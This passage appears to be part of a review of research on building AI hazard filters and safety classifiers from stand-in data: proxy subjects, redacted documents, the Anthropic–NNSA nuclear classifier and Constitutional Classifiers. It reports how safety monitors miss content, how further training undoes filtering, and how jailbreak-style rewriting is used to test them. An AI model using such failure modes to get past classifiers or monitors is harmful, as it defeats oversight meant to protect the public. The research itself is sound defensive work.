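*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) removes biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, and one language from a model trained on children's stories in two languages. Its method confines the unwanted knowledge to a set of parameters that the developer later deletes. The paper compares this method with a weak filter, which drops only articles classified as biology, and a strict one, which also drops medicine, chemistry and earth science. For the same loss of other knowledge, the method removes more biology than either filter.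 With any substitute subject, researchers must choose whether to filter related subjects too. A model can learn some biology from chemistry articles, but a filter that drops those articles also removes chemistry.

A shared substitute makes methods easier to compare. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) also used medicine in *DETER*, testing whether a model resists relearning better if its training actively pushes the subject out in addition to filtering. At one billion parameters, their model needed over 20 times as much medical text as a model protected by filtering alone before it predicted medical papers as well as an unfiltered model. Building directly on the kind of experiment that Rathi and Radford ran would be harder if each group had chosen its own restricted hazard.

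### Glasses in place of abuse

The problem is most severe for image models, because researchers cannot lawfully experiment on child sexual abuse material. Child-safety organisations recommend that developers remove all pictures of children from training collections that also contain adult sexual content. Removing only the illegal images is not enough, because a model can combine concepts it learned separately. Several large companies have pledged to follow the recommendations.

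Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, tested this advice with "a child wearing glasses" as the unwanted image. Such pictures are lawful and harmless, and glasses can change how a person looks and whether viewers take them for a child. The researchers removed pictures of children from the training data, left pictures of glasses in, and measured how easily the model could still produce a child wearing glasses.

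The substitute subject is used only in the last step. The filter looks for children, as a real one would, so its error rates apply directly. Creţu and colleagues compared more than 20 automated detectors, and none found every child. The best reached 93.9% recall on one collection but flagged 35% of the images without children. On a larger collection of about 34 million images, the detector they could feasibly run missed an estimated 519,000 pictures of children.

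They then trained image models from scratch and asked people to judge the output. Filtering made the target image harder to obtain, but 12 or fewer requests were enough for a 95% chance of getting one. The children in these images looked at least six years older than those from unfiltered models. Someone who could train the model further could bring the number of requests back to roughly the unfiltered level. A separate test, using a cartoon character that was created after the model's training data were collected, suggested that further training could undo even perfect filtering.

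Creţu and colleagues concluded that removing pictures of children from the training data offers limited protection when the developer keeps the model on its own servers and none when anyone can download it. The filtering also affected related concepts. On one dataset, for example, models trained without pictures of children had more trouble drawing playgrounds.

The comparison assumes that models handle glasses and abuse material similarly, which nobody can lawfully check. The researchers chose glasses because abuse images also combine two concepts, but they acknowledge that abuse material is more complex and that models may handle it differently. Their images all show faces, which real material may not. The child detector's errors are therefore the study's most reliable result, and the number of requests is better evidence about whether filtering can fail than about how hard real misuse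 would be.

They are also much more pessimistic about downloadable models than O'Brien and colleagues, whose filtered text models resisted a good deal of further training. Part of the reason may be that a model can learn what something looks like from relatively few pictures, whereas expert knowledge of biology consists of many facts.

### Training on one harm and testing on another

A substitute can also be another real harm. A developer with many examples of cyberattack requests but few of chemical ones may want to know whether training a classifier on the first kind helps it detect the second. Martin and Roger (2026) studied this in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, using general language models from the open Qwen3 family. Each prompt contains a written rule and a conversation, and the model answers 1 if the rule applies and 0 if it does not. Changing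 the rule should therefore change what the classifier looks for. The score is the probability the model gives to 1, divided by the total probability it gives to 1 and 0.

The researchers trained filters on 50,000 conversations about cyber harm, 50,000 about chemical harm, or film reviews as an unrelated task. Language models wrote the harm conversations. The researchers then tested whether the filters could search records of AI agents at work and spot dangerous actions that nobody had requested, a task absent from training. They measured AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one.

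Cyber was the closest of the three subjects to the target task, which involved coding work, and it transferred best. Training on it gave 75% of the improvement that training on the target gave. Adding cyber examples also helped when the researchers already had some target examples, even at 14 cyber examples to each target example. AUC measures only the order of the scores, so a classifier can rank a new kind of harm well and still need a new threshold. Setting that threshold takes examples of the new harm.

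A classifier trained on one harm can also flag too much. Martin and Roger trained a model with a rule that covered only cyber harm, and it also flagged chemical harm and misinformation under that rule. They call this overflow. It probably happens because the training conversations labelled 0 were all innocent, such as questions about defending a computer. None contained a different kind of harm, so "cyber harm" and "harm of any kind" fitted the data equally well.

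In a related failure, which the researchers call sticking, a trained model ignored a new rule. When asked whether the user was French, it still answered yes to harmful cyber conversations. Both failures mostly disappeared after the researchers trained the model further on ordinary instructions, which slightly reduced its accuracy on the original task. When they mixed the two kinds of data, the instruction data outweighed the classification data, because each classification example contributes a single token to training and the instruction answers averaged about 4,000. Training on classification first and instructions afterwards kept most of the benefit.

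Overflow is partly useful in a hazard filter, since a classifier trained on one danger may catch another that its builders had no examples of. But they can't rely on it, because the prompts that generated the conversations asked for clear-cut cases and told the model to avoid grey areas. A classifier that flags an obvious chemical request may still miss a subtle one. In a chat service, overflow would block requests that the rule allows. Martin and Roger tested only a few tasks and ran most of their experiments on one family of models.

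### Which findings should carry over

Of the results obtained with a stand-in subject, the ranking of methods is the most likely to hold for a real hazard. Rathi and Radford compared token and document filtering on medicine, using the same web text and underlying model for both, so anything that makes medicine easy to filter helped both methods. The reason token filtering did better should also apply to a real hazard. A long paper on laboratory methods may be harmless apart from one paragraph, and a document filter has to either remove the whole paper or leave that paragraph in.

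The ranking could still reverse if the danger comes from how harmless pieces fit together. No single token would look hazardous, so a classifier that judges the whole document might do better. Filtering medical text doesn't test this, because Rathi and Radford removed text for being about medicine, not for what a reader could do with it.

Scaling trends probably carry over too, in a limited sense. The finding that filtering grows more effective with scale is based on comparing filtered and unfiltered models of the same size. Both kinds of model got better at medicine as they grew, but the filtered ones improved more slowly. Creţu and colleagues measured the absolute difficulty of getting an unwanted image and found that it fell when they moved to the larger collection, which is compatible with the first result. The widening gap between filtered and unfiltered models therefore offers little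 reassurance to a developer who wants to stay below a fixed level of dangerous ability.

Rathi and Radford also say the trend might reverse, because very capable models might learn a subject from the few examples the filter misses. They ask for tests on models with more than seven billion parameters, a size that is still small compared with the models developers now sell.

Error rates and thresholds should not carry over from medicine to weapons-relevant text, because medicine is common and weapons-relevant text is rare. With an error rate of 11% on both kinds of token, 89% of the token classifier's flags would be correct if half of all tokens were medical, but less than 0.1% would be correct if one in ten thousand were. The document classifier flagged 18% of pages as medical. Going by the labels a Llama model gave web pages for O'Brien and colleagues, under 1% of their collection was even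 close to a biological hazard. A threshold that gives the best F1 for medicine would discard a huge amount of harmless text for each dangerous passage it caught.

Medical text is also easier to recognise than dangerous text. Exams and journals define medicine by topic, and a general-purpose model can label it without expert help. A dangerous virology paper and a legitimate one may share a topic and nearly all of their vocabulary but differ in a few practical details. The small loss of biology in the medical experiments therefore probably understates how much nearby science would be lost with a real filter.

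Of these figures, the cost of labels transfers least to dangerous text. Rathi and Radford got their labels from models far more capable than the ones they were training. They point out that this advantage shrinks as the trained model grows, and a developer building the most capable model has no stronger model to label its data. The developer's experts would have to check the labels, and few people know enough to do this for weapons-relevant text.

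Some developers of models trained on genetic sequences and proteins have removed the dangerous material directly, without using a substitute. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the training data for one of these models, Evo 2, leaves out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. Developers can filter genomes by name because a genome database records which organism each sequence came from, whereas ordinary text has no such label.

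## Redacted documents and shareable indicator lists

Government agencies and weapons laboratories that hold dangerous documents can share them with an AI developer in two reduced forms. They can redact the documents by deleting the details that make them usable, which leaves the developer with real text that has gaps in it. Or they can abstract the documents into an indicator list, which gives the developer criteria but no text.

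Abstraction has a working example, a classifier for nuclear-weapons conversations that Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) announced in August 2025. No published study appears to have trained a weapons-related filter on redacted text, so the evidence on redaction comes from diplomatic cables, court cases and privacy research.

### What a classifier can learn from redacted text

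A redacted document keeps its vocabulary, its genre and the text around the gaps. A classifier trained on bread recipes with the quantities, temperatures and times deleted could still learn to recognise a bread recipe, but not to tell a recipe that works from one that doesn't.

More formally, split each document into a context *c* and a detail *d*, where *d* is the part that the agency deletes. A classifier trained on redacted text sees only *c*, so the most it can learn is:

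P(hazardous | *c*) = the share of documents with context *c* that are hazardous

If one in ten papers with a given context contains the dangerous detail, the filter, whatever its threshold, must either flag all ten, nine of them wrongly, or pass all ten and miss the dangerous one. Proxy corpora have a similar weakness because their labels follow topics. Redacted documents should still be better than published papers in one respect, because their contexts come from real dangerous documents, possibly including subjects that the makers of a public corpus left out as too sensitive.

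The filter is also likely to miss text that gives the detail without its usual surroundings. A chat message might contain only the redacted quantity, with none of the technical prose the filter learned to recognise.

Deleting items from a document has little effect on a classifier's performance when those items don't decide the label. In *Redakto*, Saha, Röhr and Bießmann (2026) trained three models to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation, using case documents of about 2,000 tokens, each containing about 86 names, dates, places and organisations. They then tested the models on copies in which software had masked those items. The best model's F1 was 0.86 on the originals and between 0.84 and 0.86 on the masked copies, and the other two models lost at most 0.03.

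That result offers only limited reassurance for hazard filters, because Saha and colleagues trained on original text and tested on redacted text, while a filter builder would do the reverse. A person's name also rarely determines whether a court finds a violation, whereas an agency deletes the details that make a document dangerous.

### Learning the redaction marks

If every hazardous training document contains redaction marks, such as black boxes or the word "deleted", and no harmless one does, the classifier can learn to detect the marks and ignore the subject. It would score very well on a test set with the same pattern but fail on web pages, which have no such marks.

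The closest measurement concerns classification markings, which leak the label in the same way. Zainab, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Classical and Transformer-Based Models for Document Sensitivity Classification*, used US diplomatic cables published by WikiLeaks. Officials had labelled each cable when they wrote it, and the text still contained traces of the labels, such as codes at the start of paragraphs and distribution notices. A simple word-frequency classifier reached 99.0% accuracy on the raw cables, and the same type of classifier reached 86.26% on a cleaned set of 16,000 cables.

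Zainab and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to the markings, but the two sets contain different cables, so some of the drop may come from the sampling. Cleaning also left length as a clue to the label, since the typical sensitive cable had 276 words and the typical non-sensitive one had 64. The researchers report that length alone predicted the label much less well than their models did, but they don't give the figure.

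Redacted documents still have broken sentences and missing numbers after the redaction marks are removed. A classifier might learn that hazardous text lacks numbers and would then label an intact dangerous document harmless. Builders could reduce this risk by deleting the same kinds of detail, at the same rate, from the harmless documents, so that gaps no longer predict the label.

Existing redactions can also distort a test. *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026) evaluates a tool that redacts records so that charging decisions can be race-blind. Some of the records already had black boxes over names, which disrupted text recognition and caused further errors. The boxes also hid information that the tool was supposed to find, so its coverage could have looked better than it was. The researchers used GPT-5.5 to detect earlier redactions and excluded the affected documents. In a small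 manual check, the detector found 92.5% of the redacted documents, and 64.9% of the documents it flagged were redacted.

One recent classifier learned from some redacted text. Dobrovolskyi (2026), in *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model*, trained a 27-billion-parameter model to sort documents into seven categories, such as medical, financial and confidential. GPT-4 wrote about half of the 78,358 training examples. It also wrote 900 boundary cases, including partly redacted documents and files belonging to several categories. Dobrovolskyi doesn't report how many were redacted or give separate results for them.

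The model classified 95.0% of 1,000 test documents correctly, including all 100 confidential ones. The test documents were synthetic too, because classified content has no public benchmark. Dobrovolskyi's examples of confidential content include "top secret" markings, so the model may have identified all 100 confidential documents partly by spotting such labels.

Better experiments would need genuine documents that researchers can share, and these are rare. *Providing More Efficient Access To Government Records* (2020) describes a collection of 3,801 government documents, 502 of them with sensitive content. Other researchers had used the collection to train classifiers, but it cannot be redistributed because of the sensitive content.

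### Whether readers can recover the deletions

Redaction makes a document safe to share only if readers can't work out the deleted text. They might recover it from the file, infer it from what remains, or piece it together from other documents.

Computer files often contain information that isn't visible on the page. *Story Beyond the Eye* (Bland, Iyer and Levchenko, 2022) examined 11 popular PDF redaction tools. Two left the redacted text in the file, and the others removed it but left information that helped to identify it. In public documents, including US court records, the study found more than 6,000 redactions whose text anyone could copy, and over 300 others that were vulnerable even though the text had been removed.

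Short deletions with few plausible answers are the easiest to recover. Bland and colleagues estimate that a typical PDF made with Microsoft Word leaks about 13 bits about a deleted surname, enough to pick out one person among about 8,000. A deleted paragraph has far more possible contents, so the same leak would reveal little about it. An agency could avoid leaks from the page layout by sharing plain text with an identical mark for every deletion.

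Readers may still be able to infer removed information from the words left in a redacted document. Jeon, Kim and Shin (2026) measured this in *RedacBench*, using 514 essays and emails from students, companies and government. They listed 8,053 facts that a reader could infer from the originals and marked those that broke a written security policy. Several language models then redacted the texts, and another model judged which facts a reader could still infer.

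In Jeon and colleagues' tests on office email, masking sensitive words removed only 36% to 52% of the sensitive facts, depending on the model. Rewriting the text removed more. GPT-5-mini did best, removing 80.9% in two rounds of rewriting, but only 37.6% of the harmless facts survived. The judging model's error rates were below 3%, too low to explain differences of this size. An expert redacting weapons documents by hand would probably do better than these automatic methods, but the results don't show by how much.

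Lightly redacted text gives a classifier more to learn from, but it also reveals more to an attacker. *Towards Quantifying The Privacy Of Redacted Text* (2024) simulates an attacker who trains a classifier on original texts and uses it to guess the category of redacted ones. The paper counts an accurate guess as a privacy failure, although the same accuracy would be a success for someone building a filter.

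Other documents can also contain clues to the deleted fact. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein and colleagues studied whether a language model can combine such clues. They trained GPT-3.5 on the distances between well-known cities and hidden cities identified only by code numbers, with about 5,000 examples for each hidden city. No example named the hidden city, and all the known cities were at least 2,000 kilometres from it. When the researchers asked which city a code number stood for, the model named it correctly 56% of the time, without writing out any reasoning.

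The ability was unreliable. The models did poorly at identifying a mixture of two mathematical functions from examples, although they beat chance. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task given to both. Treutlein and colleagues concluded that models of that time were unlikely to make such inferences where safety was at stake, because the inferences would have to be much more complex.

That judgement is more than two years old and concerns models that newer ones have long since surpassed. Later work has studied how the ability arises. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations For Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) examines the mechanism in Gemma 3 12B, an open model, using the same city and function tasks, among others. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) studies models that use facts from earlier training to explain examples they see later. The difficulty of the inference probably matters most. A hidden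 city has a short, famous name and thousands of clues pointing to it, while a deleted laboratory detail may have few clues and no name the model already knows.

People can make such inferences too. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed a nuclear weapon on paper using only public information. According to Princeton CITP's *AI “Born Secret”?*, the government classified his work and made it illegal to distribute. An agency that redacts a document therefore has to consider both what remains on the page and what a reader could find elsewhere.

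For a hazard filter, most of this danger comes from the redacted collection, because a classifier that outputs only a score can't write out details it has inferred. A text-generating model trained on the same documents might, so a developer who receives such a collection should keep it out of the training data of any model that writes text.

### Classifying from a written description

An indicator list contains no text from the documents, so it has no redaction marks and no redacted text that could be recovered from the file. The developer still has to turn the list into a filter. A language model can read the criteria alongside each conversation and judge whether they apply, or a model can write examples that fit the list, which the developer then uses to train a smaller classifier.

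Written criteria are also easier to change. As *Domain Agnostic Text Redaction from Natural Language Rules using Instruction Tuning* (2026) points out, a conventional classifier needs new data, expert labels and training whenever the definition of sensitive content changes. A model that follows written rules may need only a new rule.

Larooij and Graus (2026), in *To Redact, or not to Redact?*, tested how much a written description helps models identify sentences that reveal internal deliberation, which US agencies may withhold from the public. They used 4,502 sentences from Clinton White House documents and emails. The simplest prompt named the legal exemption without explaining it. Another included the legal criteria and instructions to apply them step by step.

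The criteria helped a small model and not a larger one:

| Model and instructions | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B, exemption named only | 0.708 | 0.458 | 0.556 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, criteria and steps | 0.542 | 0.746 | 0.628 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, criteria, steps and worked examples | 0.542 | 0.800 | 0.646 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, exemption named only | 0.554 | 0.808 | 0.658 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, criteria and steps | 0.507 | 0.778 | 0.614 |

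Gemini 2.5 Flash's training data probably included the exemption, since the law is public. An indicator list from a weapons agency may contain distinctions that no model has learned, so it could help a larger model more than these results suggest. Larooij and Graus added the criteria and the steps together, so their experiment can't separate the two effects.

Labelled examples were still valuable. In an earlier study, BERT, a much older and smaller model, reached an F1 of 0.720 after training on labelled sentences, higher than any version in the table. BERT had some advantage in this comparison because its training and test sentences could come from the same documents. The worked examples that raised the small model's recall were also real sentences with expert labels, which a developer with only an indicator list doesn't have.

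An agency also can't include classified warning signs in a shareable list. A filter built from such a list, like one trained on redacted documents, may therefore miss a conversation whose only warning sign is classified.

### The nuclear classifier

Anthropic began working with the NNSA, which looks after the US nuclear stockpile, in April 2024. NNSA staff spent a year trying to get dangerous information from Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, in a secure environment. The agency then used what they learned to write a list of nuclear risk indicators, which separate worrying conversations about weapons development from ordinary ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that allowed sharing with Anthropic.

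Anthropic turned the list into a classifier that runs during conversations. To test it, the company used example prompts from the NNSA to generate hundreds more, some concerning and some benign. It ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked that the scores matched the expected labels. Anthropic refined the classifier using the agency's comments, and the two repeated the cycle.

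Model-written prompts suited both sides because the NNSA could not share its classified information and Anthropic could not share its users' conversations. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300 prompts.

Anthropic describes using the prompts to validate and refine the classifier, while Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* says the company also used them to train it. Anthropic hasn't said whether the published results come from new prompts or from ones that had already guided its refinements. If it reused prompts, the results probably overstate the classifier's performance.

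### The arithmetic of the test

Anthropic reported that the classifier detected 94.8% of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the benign ones and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. It called the testing preliminary. These figures show how many of the prompts were harmful, which Anthropic didn't publish. With no false positives, every mistake was a harmful prompt that the classifier missed, so:

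share of prompts that were harmful = (1 − accuracy) / (1 − detection rate) = 0.038 / 0.052 ≈ 73%

A test of 300 prompts would therefore have had about 220 harmful prompts and 80 benign ones. FedScoop reported "more than 300" prompts. If the total was just above 300, the published percentages fit 12 missed prompts out of about 230 harmful ones, with about 85 benign prompts.

Eighty benign prompts are too few to show that false positives are rare. If the true false-positive rate is *f*, the chance of seeing none in 80 independent prompts is (1 − *f*)^80. That chance falls to 5% when *f* is about 3.7%, so a test with no false positives rules out only rates above 3.7% with 95% confidence. With 85 benign prompts, the limit is 3.5%.

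If one conversation in a thousand is harmful and the false-positive rate is 3.7%, only about one flag in forty would be correct. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 benign prompts with no false positives.

The detection rate is better supported because most of the prompts were harmful. Twelve misses in 230 are compatible with a true detection rate of roughly 91% to 97%. Both ranges account only for chance in which prompts the test included. They assume that real conversations resemble the test prompts, but Anthropic says real traffic was more complex than the clear examples in its synthetic data.

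### What happened in use

Anthropic ran the classifier on a percentage of Claude's traffic as an experimental safeguard. It soon wrongly flagged some conversations in which users were discussing news about nuclear weapons after events in the Middle East. Anthropic had taken the zero false positives in testing as a sign that the classifier would not flag legitimate educational, medical and research discussions, but the test gave little warning of this kind of error.

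A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, corrected the mistakes by using the extra context to identify the exchanges as harmless discussion of current events. The classifier on its own is therefore better suited to choosing conversations for review than to blocking them automatically.

The classifier also caught deliberately harmful prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running. This is a fairer test than having testers write prompts with the classifier in mind. Anthropic says the classifier performs well on real traffic, but has published neither its error rates for that traffic nor the number of testers' prompts it missed. As with O'Brien and colleagues' keyword list, measuring how much the filter misses would require a labelled sample of the text it let through.

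Anthropic planned to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. An indicator list suits this kind of sharing because, once an agency has cleared it for private companies, each company can build its own filter without handling classified documents.

Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who has a background in nuclear safety, calls Anthropic's promise "security theater" and argues that the classifier is moot if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets. *Anthropic Has a Plan* (Gault, 2025) reported her criticism, and the AI Now Institute quotes it on its website.

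Khlaaf's argument is strong when the danger comes from secret facts, since a model can't repeat a secret it has never learned or inferred. It is weaker when the danger comes from gathering and explaining public information, as Phillips did in 1976. Claude could help someone do that, and a shareable list can describe it without revealing anything secret. If Khlaaf is right about what Claude knows, the indicators the NNSA had to leave out matter less for Claude's own answers than for classified material that a user brings into the conversation.

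## Text written by models to resemble hazardous material

A developer who has only a list of criteria, as Anthropic had for its nuclear classifier, can ask a language model to write examples that fit them. The resulting text is realistic but not meant to be usable. The examples need no separate labeling, because the developer requests either a hazardous or a harmless one and records which.

### From a written policy to labelled examples

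Builders usually start with a written policy on what the filter should block and allow. Anthropic calls its policy a constitution. One example rule in Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* is that Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making the chemicals that the Chemical Weapons Convention restricts most.

A language model writes prompts or whole conversations for each item in the policy. To add variety, the builder has a model translate, paraphrase or reformat them. Another model checks the results and discards any that don't match their labels, such as a refusal labeled as a harmful answer.

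The harmless examples matter as much as the harmful ones. If every harmful example mentions a poison and every harmless one is about gardening, the classifier only has to detect mentions of poison. It would then block toxicologists and crime novelists. Builders therefore add hard negatives, which are harmless examples that closely resemble harmful ones. For instance, a journalist's question about how police investigated a past attack shares many words with a request for help with a new one.

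*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes the most systematic use of hard negatives. HaloGuard is a pair of open-weight classifiers from Astroware AI that screen prompts before they reach a chatbot. Its policy has 46 parts, 29 harmful and 17 harmless, divided into 2,940 subcategories. The training, validation and test sets hold about 1.26 million prompts, or roughly 430 per subcategory. For every harmful subcategory, the developers generated a harmless counterpart that keeps the topic and vocabulary and changes only the intent, for example to teaching, journalism, defence or medical care. They also added a pool of everyday prompts, because a filter can raise false alarms on text unrelated to the hazard.

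The idea comes from earlier work on tasks such as judging whether a review is positive. Researchers edited documents just enough to reverse the correct label. Classifiers trained only on the originals or only on the edited versions failed on the other set.

Twins also avoid a problem in the training data for *Deep Ignorance*, where a language model had rewritten most of the hazardous documents but few of the harmless ones. When the same generator writes both classes, a classifier can't use the generator's style to predict the label. HaloGuard's developers likewise included all 46 of their languages in both classes, so that the classifier would not learn to treat Tamil, for example, as suspicious.

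Model-written examples, both harmful and harmless, can differ from what real people type. HaloGuard's developers warn that freely generated prompts tend to be clean and uniform, which makes a classifier look more accurate than it is, so they imitated the register of real text collections. Averaged over seven public benchmarks, their smaller model reached an F1 of 0.909, flagged 4.3% of harmless prompts and missed 9.5% of harmful ones. The larger model reached 0.920 and flagged 3.5% of harmless prompts. These are the company's own figures, and it attributes most of the apparent misses to wrong labels in the benchmarks. The benchmarks cover general harms such as toxic chat, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the models detect weapons-related text.

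### Constitutional Classifiers

The method took its present form for conversation filters in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic. A helpful-only model wrote queries covering every category of a constitution, then wrote harmful and harmless answers to them, and another model removed accidental refusals. The researchers produced more examples by translating and paraphrasing these, varying the instructions that came before them, and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreak attempts.

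One classifier trained on this material reads the user's input, and a second reads the chatbot's answer as it appears and can stop it partway through. Across five classifier sizes, detection improved steadily with size. It also improved with more training data and more kinds of rewriting.

For one version of the system, Sharma and colleagues published a constitution on chemical weapons. Its harmful part covers acquiring, producing and delivering the most restricted chemicals. The harmless part is much longer and contains three kinds of content:

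- Ordinary chemistry, such as cooking, medicines, batteries and laboratory safety. It also includes "very basic or vague" information about chemical weapons, so the boundary depends on detail as well as topic.
- Other kinds of wrongdoing, such as counterfeiting money or running a Ponzi scheme. These are harmful, but they are not this filter's job.
- Innocent activities described in words from the harmful list, such as scaling up production in agriculture or developing release systems for a computer program.

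The second group guards against the overflow that Martin and Roger found. A classifier can't succeed by learning to detect "harm of any kind" when many of its harmless examples describe crimes. The third group likewise keeps a classifier from succeeding by learning individual phrases.

Because a list covers only what its writers thought of, Sharma and colleagues also trained on pools of harmless text, which they collected from outside contractors rather than from users' conversations. The prototype's pool was preference data, the material developers use to teach a chatbot which answers people like.

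They recommend checking that benign queries do not come near the classification boundary, where they make the data noisy. HaloGuard's developers deliberately put their harmless hard negatives there. The two approaches can be compatible, because the advice concerns automatically generated attacks and their benign counterparts, where nobody has settled which side of the boundary a query belongs on. A hard negative helps only if its label is certain. In weapons-related science, that may require an expert, which removes much of the saving from having a model write the text.

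### Refusals on real traffic

Anthropic could test these filters on Claude's real users, so there is better data on their false alarms than on those of any other filter built on stand-ins. The successor study, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), used the same kind of synthetic data. The table combines results from both studies.

| System | Year of study | Refusals on real traffic |
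|---|---|---|
| Prototype, weapons of mass destruction | 2025 | about 44% |
| Improved method, same constitution | 2025 | about 1.74% |
| Improved method, chemical weapons only | 2025 | 0.38 points above the unguarded model |
| Separate input and output classifiers | 2026 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2026 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage exchange classifier | 2026 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 2026 | 0.050% |

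Sharma and colleagues built the prototype to block as much as possible, accepting so many false alarms that it would have been useless as a product. To reduce false alarms, they greatly expanded the harmless part of the constitution, reset the thresholds and added more kinds of rewriting. They made these changes together, so the fall from 44% to 1.74% can't be credited to the better harmless examples alone. They do report that listing permitted content is essential for limiting unnecessary refusals.

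The 0.38-point figure comes from 5,000 conversations, so it amounts to about 19 extra refusals. Counting error alone gives a range of roughly 0.2 to 0.6 points.

Researchers trained these filters on synthetic text but used real text to set their thresholds. Sharma and colleagues used WildChat, a public collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT, and a benchmark of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse. They chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks but raised the false alarm rate by no more than half a percentage point on WildChat's longer conversations. The limit was 5% for single questions and for the benchmark. Cunningham and colleagues set each of their main classifiers to flag 0.1% of WildChat.

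In a Polish project, Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026, *Baszta*) built a small classifier for five kinds of content: hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime and self-harm. Their main outside test was a set of 520 adversarial prompts, 97% of which counted as crime. Labelling every prompt as crime and nothing else scored an F1 of 0.910, pooled across the five categories. When they fitted thresholds on this set, which had no harmless text, the classifier flagged every safe input as crime. Fitting them on a set that included safe text produced a usable filter, but it caught fewer of the adversarial prompts.

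### What the successor changed

Cunningham and colleagues replaced the separate input classifier with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the question, because some answers look innocent on their own. Running it on everything took 50% more compute than the earlier design, so they put a classifier that needs less compute in front of it. The final system first uses a linear probe on the chatbot's internal activity, which adds almost no compute. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system used a weighted average of their scores to decide the outcome.

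The researchers ran this system for a month from 1 December 2025, scoring real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without blocking it. It flagged 0.05% of exchanges. They compare this with the 0.38% of the 2025 paper, but that figure was measured with a different constitution and a different model. Their own rebuilt version of the older design flagged 0.073%, so the new system flagged about a third less. The two intermediate systems flagged slightly less than the final one. The final system's main gains were better resistance to attack and a reduction in computation, to about one-fortieth of what the exchange classifier uses. Paid testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts.

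A flag rate on real traffic gives an upper limit on false alarms that the nuclear classifier's 300 prompts could not. Even if every flag was wrong, the filter wrongly flagged only 0.05% of exchanges. But the rate doesn't show how many flags were right. If one exchange in 10,000 was hazardous and the filter caught them all, four out of five flags would be mistakes.

The filters also make more mistakes on some subjects than on others. Sharma and colleagues found that refusals rose more noticeably on chemistry questions than on traffic as a whole. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which describes the method's move into production, says that the company exempts some users from the real-time filters after checking them by hand. Anthropic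 warned that the production classifiers might stop fewer attacks than the ones outsiders had tested, because they were smaller and meant to raise fewer false alarms.

Hard negatives create a training difficulty that Cunningham and colleagues solved in the loss function, the formula that measures the classifier's error. Each label covers a whole exchange, but the filter has to judge an answer while the chatbot is still writing it. A harmful answer and its harmless twin may begin identically. If the formula counted every position equally, the filter would learn to score their shared opening at 0.5, although the opening is harmless. They weighted the error at each token *t* by:

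weight at *t* = exp(*z*ₜ / τ) / sum of exp(*z* / τ) over all positions

Here *z*ₜ is the probe's score averaged over the last 16 tokens, and τ sets how sharply the weight concentrates on high scores. Positions confidently scored as harmless get almost no weight, so the probe can score the shared opening as harmless without penalty. A confident alarm anywhere in a harmless exchange gets heavy weight, which suits a filter that cuts off the answer at its first alarm.

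Training the probe on more than about a quarter of the synthetic data did not improve it. Larger classifiers had benefited from more data in the 2025 study, but quantity seems to matter less for a model as simple as the probe. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that future work use training data closer to real traffic and synthetic examples aimed at the intended boundary.

### Model-written textbooks against expert papers

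None of this shows how model-written text compares with the real documents it replaces. The closest comparison comes from work on unlearning. *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether textbooks written by GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, could replace the WMDP forget sets.

The researchers gave the model only the name of a subject. The model divided the subject into 10 subfields and wrote 20 bullet points for each subfield at each of four levels, from elementary school to PhD, 800 in all. It then wrote five short chapters on each bullet point. The researchers split the 4,000 chapters into sentences and kept the 20,000 longest.

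They compared the textbooks with the expert-chosen papers and two cheaper substitutes. One was a list of key facts from the same model, and the other was a set of passages it had picked out of general training collections. They applied three unlearning methods, known as RMU, RR and ELM, to two open models, and scored each result by:

utility = −0.5 × (% change in WMDP score) + 0.5 × (average % change in general scores)

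A higher number means that the model lost more of the target knowledge for the same general damage. These are the scores for biosecurity:

| Model and method | Expert papers | Textbooks | Picked passages | Fact list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, RMU | 24.5 | 22.4 | 21.0 | 13.7 |
| Mistral 7B, RR | 29.4 | 21.5 | 11.1 | 19.2 |
| Mistral 7B, ELM | 18.8 | 13.5 | 14.9 | 8.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, RMU | 28.4 | 15.5 | 4.9 | 0.0 |
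| Llama 3 8B, RR | 26.3 | 21.4 | 22.9 | 2.8 |
| Llama 3 8B, ELM | 7.4 | 12.6 | 12.0 | 8.0 |
| Average | 22.4 | 17.8 | 14.5 | 8.7 |

In biosecurity, the expert papers scored higher than the textbooks in five of the six settings, by about a quarter on average, so Zhu and colleagues are generous in calling the textbooks comparable to the expert sets. The gap was widest with Llama 3 and RMU, where the papers cut the model's WMDP score from 71.0% to 27.8%, close to guessing, while the textbooks cut it only to 49.2%.

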